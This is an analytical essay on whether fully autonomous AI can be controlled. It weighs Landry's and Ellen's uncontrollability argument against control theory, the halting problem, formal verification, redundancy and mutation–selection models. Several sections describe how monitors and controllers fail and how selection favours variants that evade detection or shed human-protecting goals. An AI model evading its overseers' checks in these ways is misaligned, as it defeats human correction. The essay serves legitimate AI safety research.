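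Yampolskiy quotes Conant and Ashby's claim that the best simple regulator must be "isomorphic" with the system, which would mean matching it part for part. Their proof establishes only a mapping in which many states can lead to the same response, so it gives no reason to think that a controller must be as complicated as the world it controls. A controller acting on partial information probably does need a model in the ordinary sense, but the theorem doesn't determine how detailed that model must be.

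### Unpredictable systems that a controller can still steady

Even an excellent model may give poor forecasts. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, and Ellen argues that noise too small for any sensor to detect could grow into large effects. If errors grow e-fold (about 2.7 times) every two days, a forecast with a starting error of δ stays useful until the error reaches some limit *L*. This takes

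2 × ln(*L*/δ) days.

Making the measurements 1,000 times more accurate extends the forecast by 2 × ln(1,000), or about 14 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only 14 more. Forecasting such a system a century ahead would require measuring its starting state to nearly 8,000 decimal places, which no sensor could do. Step 1 is therefore clearly right about exact long-range prediction.

Some features of a chaotic system can remain predictable. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Louisville on a given day ten years from now, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January. If human survival depended on such averages, a controller often wouldn't need a detailed forecast.

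More importantly, a controller can measure again after every step. Someone balancing a broomstick on one hand can't predict its path for the next minute, but can keep it upright by moving the hand whenever it tilts. The data-rate theorem, a standard result in control theory, gives the minimum rate at which a controller must receive information to make this kind of correction.

In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) consider a system whose deviation from its target is multiplied by a fixed factor at each step and disturbed by random noise. If the factor is 1.5 and nothing intervenes, a deviation of 1 grows to more than 3,000 in 20 steps, even without the noise.

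Now suppose that the deviation starts between −4 and 4, and that a sensor reports only its direction, which takes one bit. The controller pushes back by 3. A positive deviation of up to 4 would grow to at most 6, so the push leaves it between −3 and 3. Noise adds at most 1 to its size, so it stays within the original range. The same reasoning applies to negative deviations and to every later step, so one bit per step keeps the system within 4 of its target forever. The controller doesn't need to forecast where the system will be 20 steps later.

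In general, if the deviation multiplies by *a* at each step, the controller needs about log₂(*a*) bits per step. For a deviation that doubles, an average of just over one bit is enough. Kostina and colleagues show that doubling requires three possible messages if the sensor has to choose from the same fixed set at every step. For a linear system with several instabilities, the requirements add up, according to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), so one deviation that doubles and another that quadruples would together need about three bits per step.

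By the same formula, controlling the chaotic system in the example, where errors grow by a factor of e every two days, requires about 0.72 bits of information a day. A million separate instabilities like this would need roughly 720,000 bits a day, or about eight bits per second, which is trivial for a modern computer. So a system can be practically impossible to forecast and still require very little information to control.

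The theorem assumes that the controller can push hard enough. If the controller in the worked example could never push by more than 3, a deviation above 6 would grow faster than the controller could correct it. This is why nobody can control the weather, even though the calculation requires only a small flow of data. A very large shock can also push the deviation outside any fixed range of measurements. Kostina and colleagues address this with a controller that periodically checks whether the deviation has left its expected range. If it has, the controller searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the deviation, then brings it back. But this method works only if there is no limit on how hard the controller can push.

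Real systems are also less orderly than the standard examples. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) examines a case the basic theorem does not cover, in which designers do not know exactly how the system behaves. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* explains that in non-linear systems, keeping the state near one point, keeping it within a region and bringing it back from anywhere become fundamentally different problems. A planet-wide machine population would be non-linear, and we would not know exactly how it behaves, so we cannot simply calculate how many bits its controller would need.

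The data-rate theorem shows that an unpredictable system is not necessarily uncontrollable. Landry's argument therefore requires not only that small changes have large, unforeseeable effects, but also that some of those effects go unmeasured until it is too late, or are too strong for any available correction.

### What no program can decide

Even without noise, there are limits to what a controller can work out about a program. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, a question known as the halting problem. Suppose someone had written such a checker. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then runs for ever if the result is "stops" and stops if the result is "runs for ever". The checker would be wrong about this program, so no perfect checker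 can exist.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it would cause harm. The proof uses a program that first runs another program in isolation and then harms people. It reaches the harmful step only if the isolated program stops, so a procedure that could always predict harm could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

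Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't. For example, no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it accepts exactly one password. Alfonseca and colleagues also apply the theorem to properties such as whether a machine is intelligent.

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) objects that Rice's theorem covers only the relation between a program's inputs and outputs. Traits that depend on how the program works, such as its running time or memory use, fall outside the theorem, and some of them are easy to check. This matters for physical safety because two programs with identical outputs could draw very different amounts of power. However, Fox's distinction does not invalidate Alfonseca and colleagues' proof about harmful actions,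 because they derived it directly from the halting problem.

Yampolskiy also argues from self-reference that no machine can obey every possible order. An AI ordered to "Disobey!" breaks the order whether it obeys or not. The same is true of any human employee, and it is hard to see how this would make anyone less safe. A useful definition of control would exclude contradictory orders.

The halting problem is a better argument, but it concerns procedures that have to work for every program. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge made this point a few weeks after the 2021 paper appeared. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) notes that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, anyone can predict the behavior of a program that only prints "I am not dangerous"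 and stops.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), an early version of the paper, gives a harder example: "busy beavers", very small programs that do as much as possible before stopping. The longest-running one then known with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other five-state programs appeared to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every five-state program with a computer-checked proof, and none that stopped ran for longer than the known one. No general method exists for programs of all sizes, but people settled all the five-state ones by studying them closely. The six-state programs are much harder, and one of them runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before it stops.

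Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program and take the state of the world as input, so checking the machine would amount to checking every program. CSER answers that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any computation, but people choose computations for a reason, and most problems worth solving don't require arbitrary ones. This seems right, because being able to run a dangerous program is different from running it and letting it act on the world.

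Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle solve the halting problem for them by going through every possible state. This is little help in practice, because even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A practical checker has to find some structure in the program that lets it avoid going through them all.

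The 2016 paper acknowledges that people already run billions of programs without proof of their safety, with enough confidence for practical purposes. It is much less clear whether the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. But the 2021 paper concludes that, in the best case, practical checks would have "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". The theorem therefore rules out certainty, but it does not prove the no-guarantee thesis.

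Even a small error rate can create a large risk over many modifications. If a system modified itself a million times and the checker had a one-in-a-million chance of approving a disastrous change each time, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 per cent. To keep the total below 1 per cent, the checker would need an error rate of about one in 100 million. No theorem rules out such a low rate, but engineers would have to show that they had achieved it.

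Even a program that is certain to stop can be impossible to predict in practice. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method gives its result faster than running it. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to a million is reducible, because the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the answer directly. A cryptographic hash function, which scrambles a file into a short string, appears to have no such shortcut. Ellen argues that the code of a fully autonomous AI would have to be partly irreducible to respond differently in many situations, so no controller could compute all of its behaviour in advance.

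However, a hash function called SHA-256 always produces exactly 256 bits, whatever the file, even though nobody can predict which bits they will be. Ellen accepts that people can work out some regular properties of such code in advance. Control would then depend on whether designers could make safety one of those properties, which they might do even if most of the system's behaviour remained unpredictable.

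### Building systems that people can check

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise specification. CSER notes that engineers have already verified an operating system this way, and Yampolskiy accepts that a fixed tic-tac-toe program can be fully verified and controlled. The debate is about how far this approach can extend to a system that learns.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no method can determine for every AI whether it is aligned. They therefore argue that developers should build AI systems from components and operations already proved safe, which still allows an endless variety of systems.

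One of their designs can make even an unverified model safe in a limited sense. A separate program, the judge, checks each of the model's outputs before it takes effect. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a default that the judge accepts. For example, if an AI controls the pressure in a chemical reactor where anything above 10 bar is dangerous, the system could replace any setting above that with 5 bar. Engineers could then prove that the system never sets the pressure above 10 bar, even if they don't understand how the AI makes its choices.

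The guarantee holds only if the model produces an answer in a limited time, and it can fail when the model runs repeatedly as an agent. Melo and colleagues point out that a judge designed for single outputs might not cover their combined behaviour. For instance, each change in the reactor's pressure might be safe on its own, but hundreds of rapid changes could crack the vessel. They recommend forcing an agent to reach a final state after a fixed number of steps. This would make its behaviour easier to analyse but does not suit a system meant to maintain itself indefinitely.

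Verification also covers only a mathematical description of a machine, and the real machine may differ. If the pressure gauge sticks at 8 bar, the actual pressure could rise to 12 while the program behaves exactly as proved. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit depended on physical effects that an ordinary description of the chip would have left out. Engineers can add gauges and verify more of the hardware, but every proof still rests on some assumptions about the physical world.

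The specification is a bigger problem. A limit on pressure is easy to define, but nobody knows how to write a program that takes an order for a new factory and determines whether the factory will contribute to human extinction 300 years later. Melo and colleagues say defining this judge would be the main practical difficulty. Alfonseca and colleagues also doubt that verification could work for machines that deal with epidemics or climate change, since it has succeeded mainly with restricted tasks such as train scheduling.

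Ellen replies that an AI constrained enough to be predictable would arguably be too rigid to be fully autonomous. A machine that responded to every new situation in a simple, foreseeable way could not cope with an environment as complicated as the Earth, let alone avoid damaging its ecosystems. If this is right, designers would have to choose between a system they can verify and one that can survive without people.

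Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues mathematically for a similar conclusion in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He proves that, for certain self-modification rules, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next modification will preserve that program's safety status. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute, and that such systems are no longer general.

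The second claim does not follow from the first. Suppose a heating program learns a new schedule every night but always keeps the temperature between 15 and 25 degrees. It can keep changing what it computes forever, and a short proof shows that no version will exceed the limits. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that the modification rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, which the heating program's rule never does.

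Such a rule does give up some generality, as Gumbau Mezquita could reply, but Ellen's definition of a fully autonomous AI doesn't require it to accept every possible modification. Designers could restrict a few dangerous outputs and leave the system free to learn in other ways. Ellen is right to qualify the rejoinder with "arguably", because supporting it would require showing that every restriction strong enough to protect people would also stop the system from maintaining itself.

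Ellen and Gumbau Mezquita also ask who would check the controller. Ellen holds that any controller must keep learning, so it would itself become a fully autonomous AI and need another controller. Gumbau Mezquita proves a version of this regress for supervisors that modify themselves. But checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a small program can check proofs from a far more capable system, and people can examine that program once and leave it unchanged. The regress therefore stops for any safety property the AI can prove. It remains a serious problem for judgements that nobody can turn into a proof, such as whether a new industrial process will slowly poison the soil.

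Checking also takes time, and a new version of a system can cause harm if it starts work before the check is complete. Gumbau Mezquita notes that the system could wait for the result, which would solve the problem for software. Waiting is less practical for worn machinery that keeps changing during the inspection.

Testing can't fill all the remaining gaps. Gumbau Mezquita shows that for any fixed, finite set of tests, there is a program that passes them all and misbehaves elsewhere. The paper does not claim that such a program is likely to arise by accident. Whether selection would make it likely depends on how strong correction is relative to selection, which we can't determine from computability theory.

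Formal verification is a good answer to the claim that computability theory makes safe AI impossible, because designers don't need to judge every program. They can refuse to run any that lacks a proof. The labour of verification is also becoming less of an obstacle, now that AI agents can prove difficult mathematical results in days. But a proof can protect people only from dangers that someone has specified and that the system can measure. The slow, combined effects of an entire industrial system on the environment are among the hardest dangers to specify and measure.

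### When predictions change the world

A learning system can also change what it is trying to learn about. Ellen emphasises that an autonomous AI's outputs would affect the world and return to the AI as new inputs, so no controller could predict what it would learn. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues studied a simple form of this feedback in *Performative Prediction* (2020).

Suppose an app predicts how many minutes it will take to cross a bridge. If the prediction is high, drivers choose other routes and the crossing becomes faster. Say the actual time is 30 minutes minus half the predicted time, and every week the app adopts the latest actual time as its new prediction. If it starts at 30, its predictions will be 30, 15, 22.5, 18.75 and so on, approaching 20. A prediction of 20 minutes is accurate, because the crossing then takes 20 minutes.

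Suppose drivers react more strongly, so that the actual time is 50 minutes minus 1.5 times the prediction. A prediction of 20 minutes would still come true, but the app will not reach it. If it starts at 22, its next predictions will be 17, 24.5, 13.25 and about 30. Each week's error is 1.5 times the last, although the app always uses accurate and recent data.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining settles if

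ε < γ / β.

Here ε measures how much the world's data shift when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the penalty for errors curves around the best model, and β measures how quickly the slope of that penalty changes as the data change. If the app uses squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition requires the crossing time to change by less than a minute for each minute's change in the prediction. Only the first group of drivers meets this condition.

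When the condition fails, slower learning may still work. If the app moves only halfway towards each new measurement, its predictions for the second group will be 22, 19.5 and about 20.1, and they will soon settle. But slower learning does not help if predictions reinforce themselves strongly enough. For example, if a forecast of a shortage causes so much hoarding that the real shortage is even larger, every update will increase the next forecast. Someone would then have to change how people react, perhaps by rationing the goods.

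A fully autonomous AI would influence its surroundings far more than a traffic app does, because its mines, factories and power stations would make up much of the world it was learning about. Simple retraining would therefore be less likely to settle. Even if it did, the system would not necessarily be safe, since it could make accurate predictions in a world it had made worse. For example, an AI that used a river to cool its machines might learn to predict the water temperature perfectly after making the river too warm for fish.

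## Whether correction can keep pace with selection

A controller that can't foresee everything might still keep a system safe by removing unwanted changes faster than they spread. In step 5 of the argument, Landry claims that no controller could do this for long enough. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* presents this as a strict inequality. Petillo adds that the gap is a difference in kind, so more sensors or computing power would not close it.

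If *N*(*A*) is the control that a self-maintaining system *A* needs to protect its goal-directed parts from selection, and *M*(*A*) is the most it could have, the claim is that

*N*(*A*) > *M*(*A*) for every possible *A*.

A single workable design would refute this, but nobody has a unit in which to compare the two sides.

*Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* gives a more specific version. A fully autonomous AI learns through selection as well as by computing, whereas a controller can only compute. Ellen concludes that the AI can learn to cause more effects than the controller can learn to predict, even if both have equal computing power and storage. This is probably true, but it leaves out speed. If selection finds the unpredicted effects slowly, and the controller removes the harmful ones soon after they appear, the AI's wider range of effects does no damage.

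### Why a controller might fall behind

In a reply to a reader of *The Control Problem*, Ellen argues that it takes several pieces of code to monitor the local effects of one piece. The monitoring code has side effects too, so something has to monitor that as well. If every part needs *k* monitoring parts, the total for each working part is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

With *k* = 3, five levels of monitoring require 363 extra parts for each working part, and each further level roughly triples that number. With *k* = 0.1, meaning that one monitor covers ten parts, the total including the working part never exceeds 1.12 parts per working part, however many levels are added.

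Whether *k* is above or below 1 depends on what the monitors have to detect. As Ellen argues, recording every microscopic effect of a circuit would surely take much more than one circuit. But a single smoke alarm can cover a room full of equipment because it detects only smoke. Monitoring doesn't take many resources when someone knows in advance which few signs of danger to look for, and Ellen's argument is much stronger when nobody knows this.

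Ellen also argues that interactions multiply faster than the capacity to track them. Ten parts can form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, while twenty can form 190 pairs and more than a million groups. On this view, a more capable AI is harder to control because extra capability requires extra parts.

Engineers reduce the number of possible interactions by limiting which parts can affect one another. A million parts form about 500 billion possible pairs, but if each part connects to at most six others, there are at most three million connections. Circuit breakers and fire doors serve the same purpose. The method is less reliable for heat, vibration and electromagnetic fields, which can link parts that aren't connected on any diagram, as happened in Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit.

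What counts as an error also becomes less clear at higher levels of a system. The simplest error-correcting code stores each bit three times, so that 0 becomes 000. If one bit flips and the computer reads 010, it can restore the original by majority. If two flip and it reads 110, it will wrongly change them to 111. According to Humphrys Computing's *Error detection and correction*, all such methods work only when the number of changed bits stays below some threshold, because enough changes can turn one valid pattern into another.

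A learned change usually replaces one working program with another, and a disk can store a terrible decision without corrupting a bit. One reader of *The Control Problem* suggested that an aligned AI could build a successor with enough error correction to stay uncorrupted until the end of the universe. Ellen replied that this attributes "a magical quality" to error correction, since success at one level is little evidence of success at the next. That seems right, because bits can be checked against a reference copy, and no such copy exists for a safe industrial economy.

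Delay adds to the problem. Ellen points out that inspecting new code takes many computing cycles, and that the code's effects may meanwhile spread too far to correct. During a ten-cycle delay, a variant that gains 3 per cent per cycle grows by about a third, which is manageable, but one that doubles every cycle grows about a thousandfold.

Finally, the controller may itself fail, and so may any controller added to supervise it. A small proof checker can end this regress only if someone can prove the property that matters. When nobody can, controllers can check one another. Three computers that compare answers don't need a fourth to supervise them, because any two can outvote a faulty third. This works well if the computers fail for different reasons. If they all learned from the same data that a slow poison is harmless, they will all give the same wrong answer.

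### A toy model of selection and removal

A small model shows what these arguments would need to prove. It adapts mutation–selection balance, a standard calculation from genetics, and its numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a population of machine parts goes through repeated cycles of copying and replacement. In every cycle, a fraction *m* of the normal parts turn into unwanted, growth-oriented variants. The variants multiply faster than normal parts by a fraction *s*, and the controller removes a fraction *d* of them. While variants are rare, their share *q* changes in each cycle by about

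*m* + (*s* − *d*) × *q*.

If *d* is larger than *s*, the share stops growing when new arrivals balance the net losses:

*q* = *m* / (*d* − *s*).

With *m* = 0.000001, *s* = 0.03 and *d* = 0.10, the share settles at about 14 in a million, even though new errors keep appearing and the controller misses 90 per cent of the existing variants in every cycle.

If the variants are harder to notice, so that *d* = 0.01, they gain a net 2 per cent per cycle. Starting from one in a million, they would reach half the population in about 700 cycles, or about 500 if new ones kept arising at the original rate. Five hundred cycles take about 29 years at three weeks per cycle and 2,500 years at five years per cycle.

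The two cases differ in whether *d* exceeds *s*. Steps 1 to 3 of Landry's argument show at most that *m* is above zero, which is true in both cases. Step 5 has to show that *d* is less than *s* for every possible design.

The debate in the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* fits this model well. The reader who saw no reason for small errors to compound pointed out that people can devote extra resources to backups and run systems below their limits. Ellen replied that this would be true if nothing selected for the errors (*s* = 0 in the model), or if the system detected and corrected them comprehensively and quickly enough (*d* > *s*). Ellen thinks a system that keeps changing its own code and hardware can't meet either condition.

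Another reader objected that the argument assumes an "incompetent superintelligence" that hasn't devoted enough of its processing to finding and correcting these effects. Petillo agreed that the system is literally incompetent, since it fails to keep its effects within its original values, but replied that allocating resources better could not help with an impossible task. This reply restates step 5 without giving a new reason for it. The reader thinks an intelligent system can increase *d*, and nothing in the model prevents that.

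The system could also reduce *m* or *s*. More accurate copying reduces *m*. If a central plan fixes how many pumps of each design the factories build, a longer-lasting pump isn't copied more often, so *s* falls for that kind of advantage. Both measures would make the system less adaptable. It is unknown how much adaptability the system could give up and still maintain itself. Ellen's case depends on the system being unable to give up enough for correction to keep pace with selection.

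### What imperfect removal leaves behind

A real system would contain many kinds of variants, with a different *d* for each, so removal would change the mix of variants that remains. An antibiotic that kills most of the bacteria in an infection leaves a larger share of resistant ones, and their descendants inherit the resistance. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear that imperfect control of AI would similarly select for systems that resist control.

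Ellen makes the same argument about a fully autonomous AI in *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*. Code gains nothing from lethal effects that the controller corrects, so selection favours lethal effects that the controller cannot correct. In the discussion of *The Control Problem*, Ellen applies this to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. If researchers remove every harmful process they can detect, the harmful processes they can't detect will gain influence, and the researchers may become overconfident.

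Suppose that one new variant in a thousand evades detection, and that the controller removes 10 per cent of ordinary variants per cycle but only 1 per cent of evaders. In a large enough population, evaders still make up half the total after about 840 cycles, compared with about 500 if every new variant could evade. Being able to detect 99.9 per cent of new variants therefore delays this point by only about 340 cycles, because the evaders multiply exponentially.

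But the calculation assumes that the controller never learns. The evaders would make up 1 per cent of the population after about 610 cycles and half of it some 230 cycles later. If the controller learned to recognise them in between and raised *d* back to 0.10, their share would start to fall. At low shares, it would halve about every ten cycles.

A variant that made up 1 per cent of all parts would almost certainly appear in the system's inventory. Recognising that it is dangerous would be harder, because a part that has spread because it works well will look like an improvement. For example, a system that tracked only output and reliability would have no reason to remove Ellen's motor controllers, which reduce vibration, even if they also leaked something toxic.

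A controller can partly counter resistance by using several checks at once. Doctors treat HIV in a similar way, with several drugs at once, because a virus that resists one drug is still vulnerable to the others. Suppose each of three independent checks misses one variant in a thousand, and any one check can remove the variants it catches faster than they multiply. Only the one variant in a billion that evades all three can then spread.

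Whether this is enough depends on the size of the population. With a billion parts and *m* at one in a million, a variant that evades all three checks would arise about once in a million cycles. With a quadrillion parts, one would arise in every cycle. Making such variants as rare as before would take five checks, which is only two more for a million times as many parts.

The result depends heavily on the checks being independent. If all five ignore soil chemistry, a variant that slowly poisons the soil will pass them all, and adding a sixth check that also ignores it will not help. The antibiotic argument is therefore weak for known dangers, where designers can combine different checks, and much stronger for dangers that nobody is measuring.

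### From occasional errors to certain failure

Even if the controller keeps variants rare, it might eventually miss one that causes a catastrophe. Landry treats this as inevitable given enough time. Whether it is inevitable depends on how the risk changes from one cycle to the next.

| Risk of catastrophe in each cycle | Total after a million cycles | Total if the system runs for ever |
| --- | --- | --- |
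| Always one in a million | 63% | Certain |
| 0.5% divided by the cycle number | About 7% | Certain, but extremely slowly |
| 0.5% divided by the square of the cycle number | 0.8% | Still under 1% |
| 0.5% at first, then half as much each time | Just under 1% | Still under 1% |

The second and third rows show roughly how fast a system has to learn. If the risk halves each time the number of completed cycles doubles, catastrophe is still certain eventually. If the risk falls by any fixed proportion greater than half with each doubling, the total risk stays finite and can be small if the initial risk is low.

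In a machine with a fixed design, the risk from design faults could plausibly keep falling, because its operators find the faults one by one and they don't come back. A system that keeps changing also keeps adding new faults. Suppose each cycle's changes add a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe, which halves in every later cycle as the system corrects the faults. Because new changes keep adding risk, the total settles at 0.2 per cent per cycle, and the chance of a catastrophe within 1,000 cycles is about 86 per cent. For the total risk per cycle to keep falling, each round of changes would have to add less risk than the one before.

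One defender of the argument, replying to readers of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, gives a reason to doubt this. Earlier machines became easier to control as people learned more about them. But an AI that is also learning keeps producing new unknowns, so nobody can assume that their number will ever fall.

This is a good reason to withhold a guarantee, but it doesn't show that the number of unknowns can't fall. A mature system might change less each year, or test its changes more thoroughly as it gained experience. Landry would have to show that the world always forces it to make risky changes at some minimum rate.

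The infinite future may also matter less than it seems. In *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, Ellen takes the long term to be about 500 years, or about 8,700 three-week cycles. A constant risk of one in a million per cycle would total about 0.9 per cent over that period, below the 1 per cent ceiling Ellen suggested in an earlier essay.

Demonstrating such a low risk would be extremely hard. Engineers would need about three million cycles without a catastrophe to show, by observation alone and with 95 per cent confidence, that the risk is below one in a million per cycle. At three weeks per cycle, that would take more than 170,000 years. So they would have to infer the risk from theory and from tests of smaller parts instead, and those inferences would be weakest for effects that appear only when the whole system runs. This difficulty supports the no-guarantee thesis much more than it supports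 convergence.

### Sandberg on reliability, and the conversations with Landry

Anders Sandberg, who worked through the argument with Landry, has also described how unreliable parts can form a very reliable system. In *What Happens After Superintelligence?* (2025), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, he first explains that a constant hourly risk of going wrong limits how long a task an AI agent can finish. If the risk is 1 per cent an hour, the agent has an even chance of lasting about 69 hours.

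Sandberg then recalls an objection that the mathematician John von Neumann faced when he wanted to build a larger computer. Its radio valves failed so often that a bigger machine, people told him, would always be broken. Von Neumann's answer was to replace each logic gate with three and take the majority result. If each gate fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the voting works perfectly, the group fails with probability

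3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If three gates each fail independently 1 per cent of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. Taking a majority vote of three such groups reduces this to about 0.00003 per cent. But if each gate fails 60 per cent of the time, the majority of three is wrong about 65 per cent of the time, and adding more gates increases the error rate. Redundancy therefore helps only when the gates' failure rate is below a threshold, which is lower if the voting circuits can also fail.

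Sandberg suspects that AI has a similar threshold and might cross it within a few years, though nobody knows where it is. Reliable AI agents could then monitor other agents and raise the alarm when something went wrong. The Future of Life Institute's interview also includes a warning that greater reliability would let agents take on much longer tasks. Greater reliability would therefore make control easier but also bring fully autonomous AI closer.

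Von Neumann's result is the best available account of how correction could outpace error, but it applies to faults that arise independently in each part. His gates failed at random, and their faults did not spread. Selection can make faults more alike, because a variant that causes one voter to err may spread until all of them err in the same way. To extend the result to Landry's case, someone would have to show that the voters stay different from one another under selection.

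In their discussions, Sandberg and Landry approached the problem from the opposite direction, by looking for limits. According to *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, their first conversation was exploratory and took place at a conference panel. In the second they specified a control theory of advanced AI, and in the fourth they introduced a framework of inputs and outputs connecting the AI, its control system and the human environment. In the fifth they arrived at the hashiness model of functions that scramble their input.

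It took eight hours of conversation to convey the model clearly to Sandberg. The project's organisers quote Sandberg describing the aim as finding limits on the predicates, or yes-or-no tests, that an alignment system could use to keep an AI's output within a desired set.

Whether such a test exists depends on more than how scrambled the AI's output is. Suppose the AI produces unpredictable strings of bits, and the lethal ones are those that begin with 1. A filter that reads the first bit would block them all, however complicated the AI is. It would fail only if the danger depended on what the outside world does with the string, and the world scrambled the string as thoroughly as the AI does. A proof that no such test exists would therefore need an assumption about how finely safe and lethal actions are mixed.

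It is hard to justify assuming that the world turns actions into survival or extinction as unpredictably as a hash function. People have often recognised whole classes of dangerous industrial activity and stopped them. If outcomes were that unpredictable, learning could not have improved their odds. Safe and fatal actions could be much more finely mixed on a scale that nobody has tried, but a mathematical model can't settle that without evidence from chemistry and ecology.

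### The aircraft door, cancer and a parasite in rats

Much of the debate over step 5 relies on examples. One objection is that engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates. One reply was about a Boeing 737 MAX that lost a panel in flight in January 2024. The panel, which filled an unused exit, blew out because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it in place. Nobody died, but someone could have been sitting next to it.

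The reply in the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* notes that this happened after two fatal crashes of the same type of aircraft had already led to tighter controls. It describes a hypothetical worker distracted by a text message and another who skips an inspection after an argument at home. No control system could cover every such detail, and the combination that causes the accident may occur at a level nobody is monitoring.

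This shows that control sometimes fails, which the critics had already accepted, but not that failures accumulate. After the accident, regulators grounded similar aircraft and airlines found loose bolts on some of them, so one failure helped to prevent others. Aircraft also don't reproduce, so they can't pass on a defect such as missing bolts. A closer comparison would be a factory that skips inspections, and so delivers aircraft sooner and wins more orders. Selection could favour that factory, at least until its aircraft began to have accidents.

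Ellen adds that aircraft software stays much the same from flight to flight, unlike the code of a learning system. Another difference, according to Petillo, is that people have a strong reason to correct damage to the living world because they depend on it, and machines would not. For example, industry used chlorofluorocarbons for decades before chemists warned in 1974 that they could destroy ozone, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987. The correction came late but worked, partly because everyone involved needed the ozone layer's protection from ultraviolet light. An AI would have to get that motive from its goals, which, on this argument, selection would erode.

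Petillo also compares an AI's growth-oriented parts to cancer. The immune system suppresses most cells that become cancerous, but some resist and kill the body. Petillo leaves open whether an AI would suppress such parts better than the immune system does because of its intelligence, or worse because of its scale and complexity.

A system's control over its parts can grow with its size. An elephant has many times more cells than a human, but it does not get cancer correspondingly more often. One likely reason is that elephants have about 20 copies of a gene that stops damaged cells from dividing, while humans have one. But elephants acquired this protection over millions of years, because those with weaker defences left fewer offspring. A singleton would have no population of rivals in which selection could improve its defences, so it would have to design them in advance.

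Cancer is also a poor model for the variants that worry Landry most. A tumour usually dies with its host, so each new cancer has to start from the beginning, whereas a successful software variant could spread and last for centuries. Tumours also harm the body, while Petillo notes that growth-oriented parts might help an AI survive.

*The Control Problem* uses the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* to argue that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee control. Infected rats can lose their fear of the smell of cats, which makes cats more likely to eat them, and the parasite can then reproduce inside the cat. A single-celled organism takes over part of the behaviour of a much more capable animal. Petillo uses the same example but mistakenly calls the parasite a virus. Ellen says the parasite has infected about 30 per cent of humans and affects their behaviour too, but the evidence for those effects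 is mostly correlational and disputed.

The example shows that a capable host can fail to detect a simple parasite, but rats cannot study what infects them. Humans identified the parasite, worked out its life cycle and developed tests for it. An AI that could inspect its own parts would have similar advantages, at least once it had reason to look.

Ellen acknowledges a more serious flaw in the analogy. The new variants might not be parasites, because they could help the rest of the machine population grow. In terms of selection, the humans who restrain that growth for their own benefit would then be the parasites. A safety system that removed useful variants would be like a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria, and selection would tend to eliminate it.

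This is a better argument than the original analogy because it explains why *d* itself might fall. Suppose protecting humans reduces a factory's growth per cycle by 2 per cent. Factories that stop protecting humans will expand faster and gradually replace the others, even if every inspection worked at first. In Avida, Charles Ofria could keep adjusting the controls from outside the population, but in a fully autonomous AI the controls would be part of the population under selection.

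The argument applies more to some kinds of correction than to others. Selection should preserve the checks that protect the machines, because a system that lost all its checks would soon fill up with real parasites. Checks that protect only humans are at risk. Designers could try to make the two inseparable, for example by having factories withhold parts and power from any site that fails a safety inspection. A missing inspection is also much easier to detect than a slow poison. Sites that dropped the protection would be at a disadvantage, but only while enough factories continued to enforce the rule.

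### How much of the original goals would disappear

Step 6 goes further than step 5, with the claim that any goals less than maximally efficient for the parts' own needs will give way to ones that are. But selection in living things often stops well short of a maximum. *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* gives an example in another context: the light-sensitive cells of the human eye sit behind the wiring that carries their signals because evolution happened to take that path. A self-redesigning machine might escape such dead ends more easily, but not every departure from maximum efficiency would disappear quickly.

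How quickly selection removes a goal depends on how much the goal hinders reproduction. According to the formula for the spread of an advantageous gene, a variant that gained a 3 per cent reproductive advantage by dropping a goal would take about 2,300 cycles to spread through a quadrillion parts, or about 130 years at three weeks per cycle. If the advantage were only 0.0001 per cent, it would take about 69 million cycles, or roughly four million years.

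Unrepaired copying errors could also erase a goal that takes few resources to maintain. If they disabled it in one in a million parts per cycle, half the parts would lose it within about 40,000 years. Comparing backup copies could greatly slow this loss.

A goal that requires the machines to give up a lot of resources could therefore disappear within Ellen's 500 years, while one that requires very little could last many times longer. To keep humans alive, the machines would have to give up enough energy, land and material to leave the Earth liveable, and how long that goal lasts depends on how much that is.

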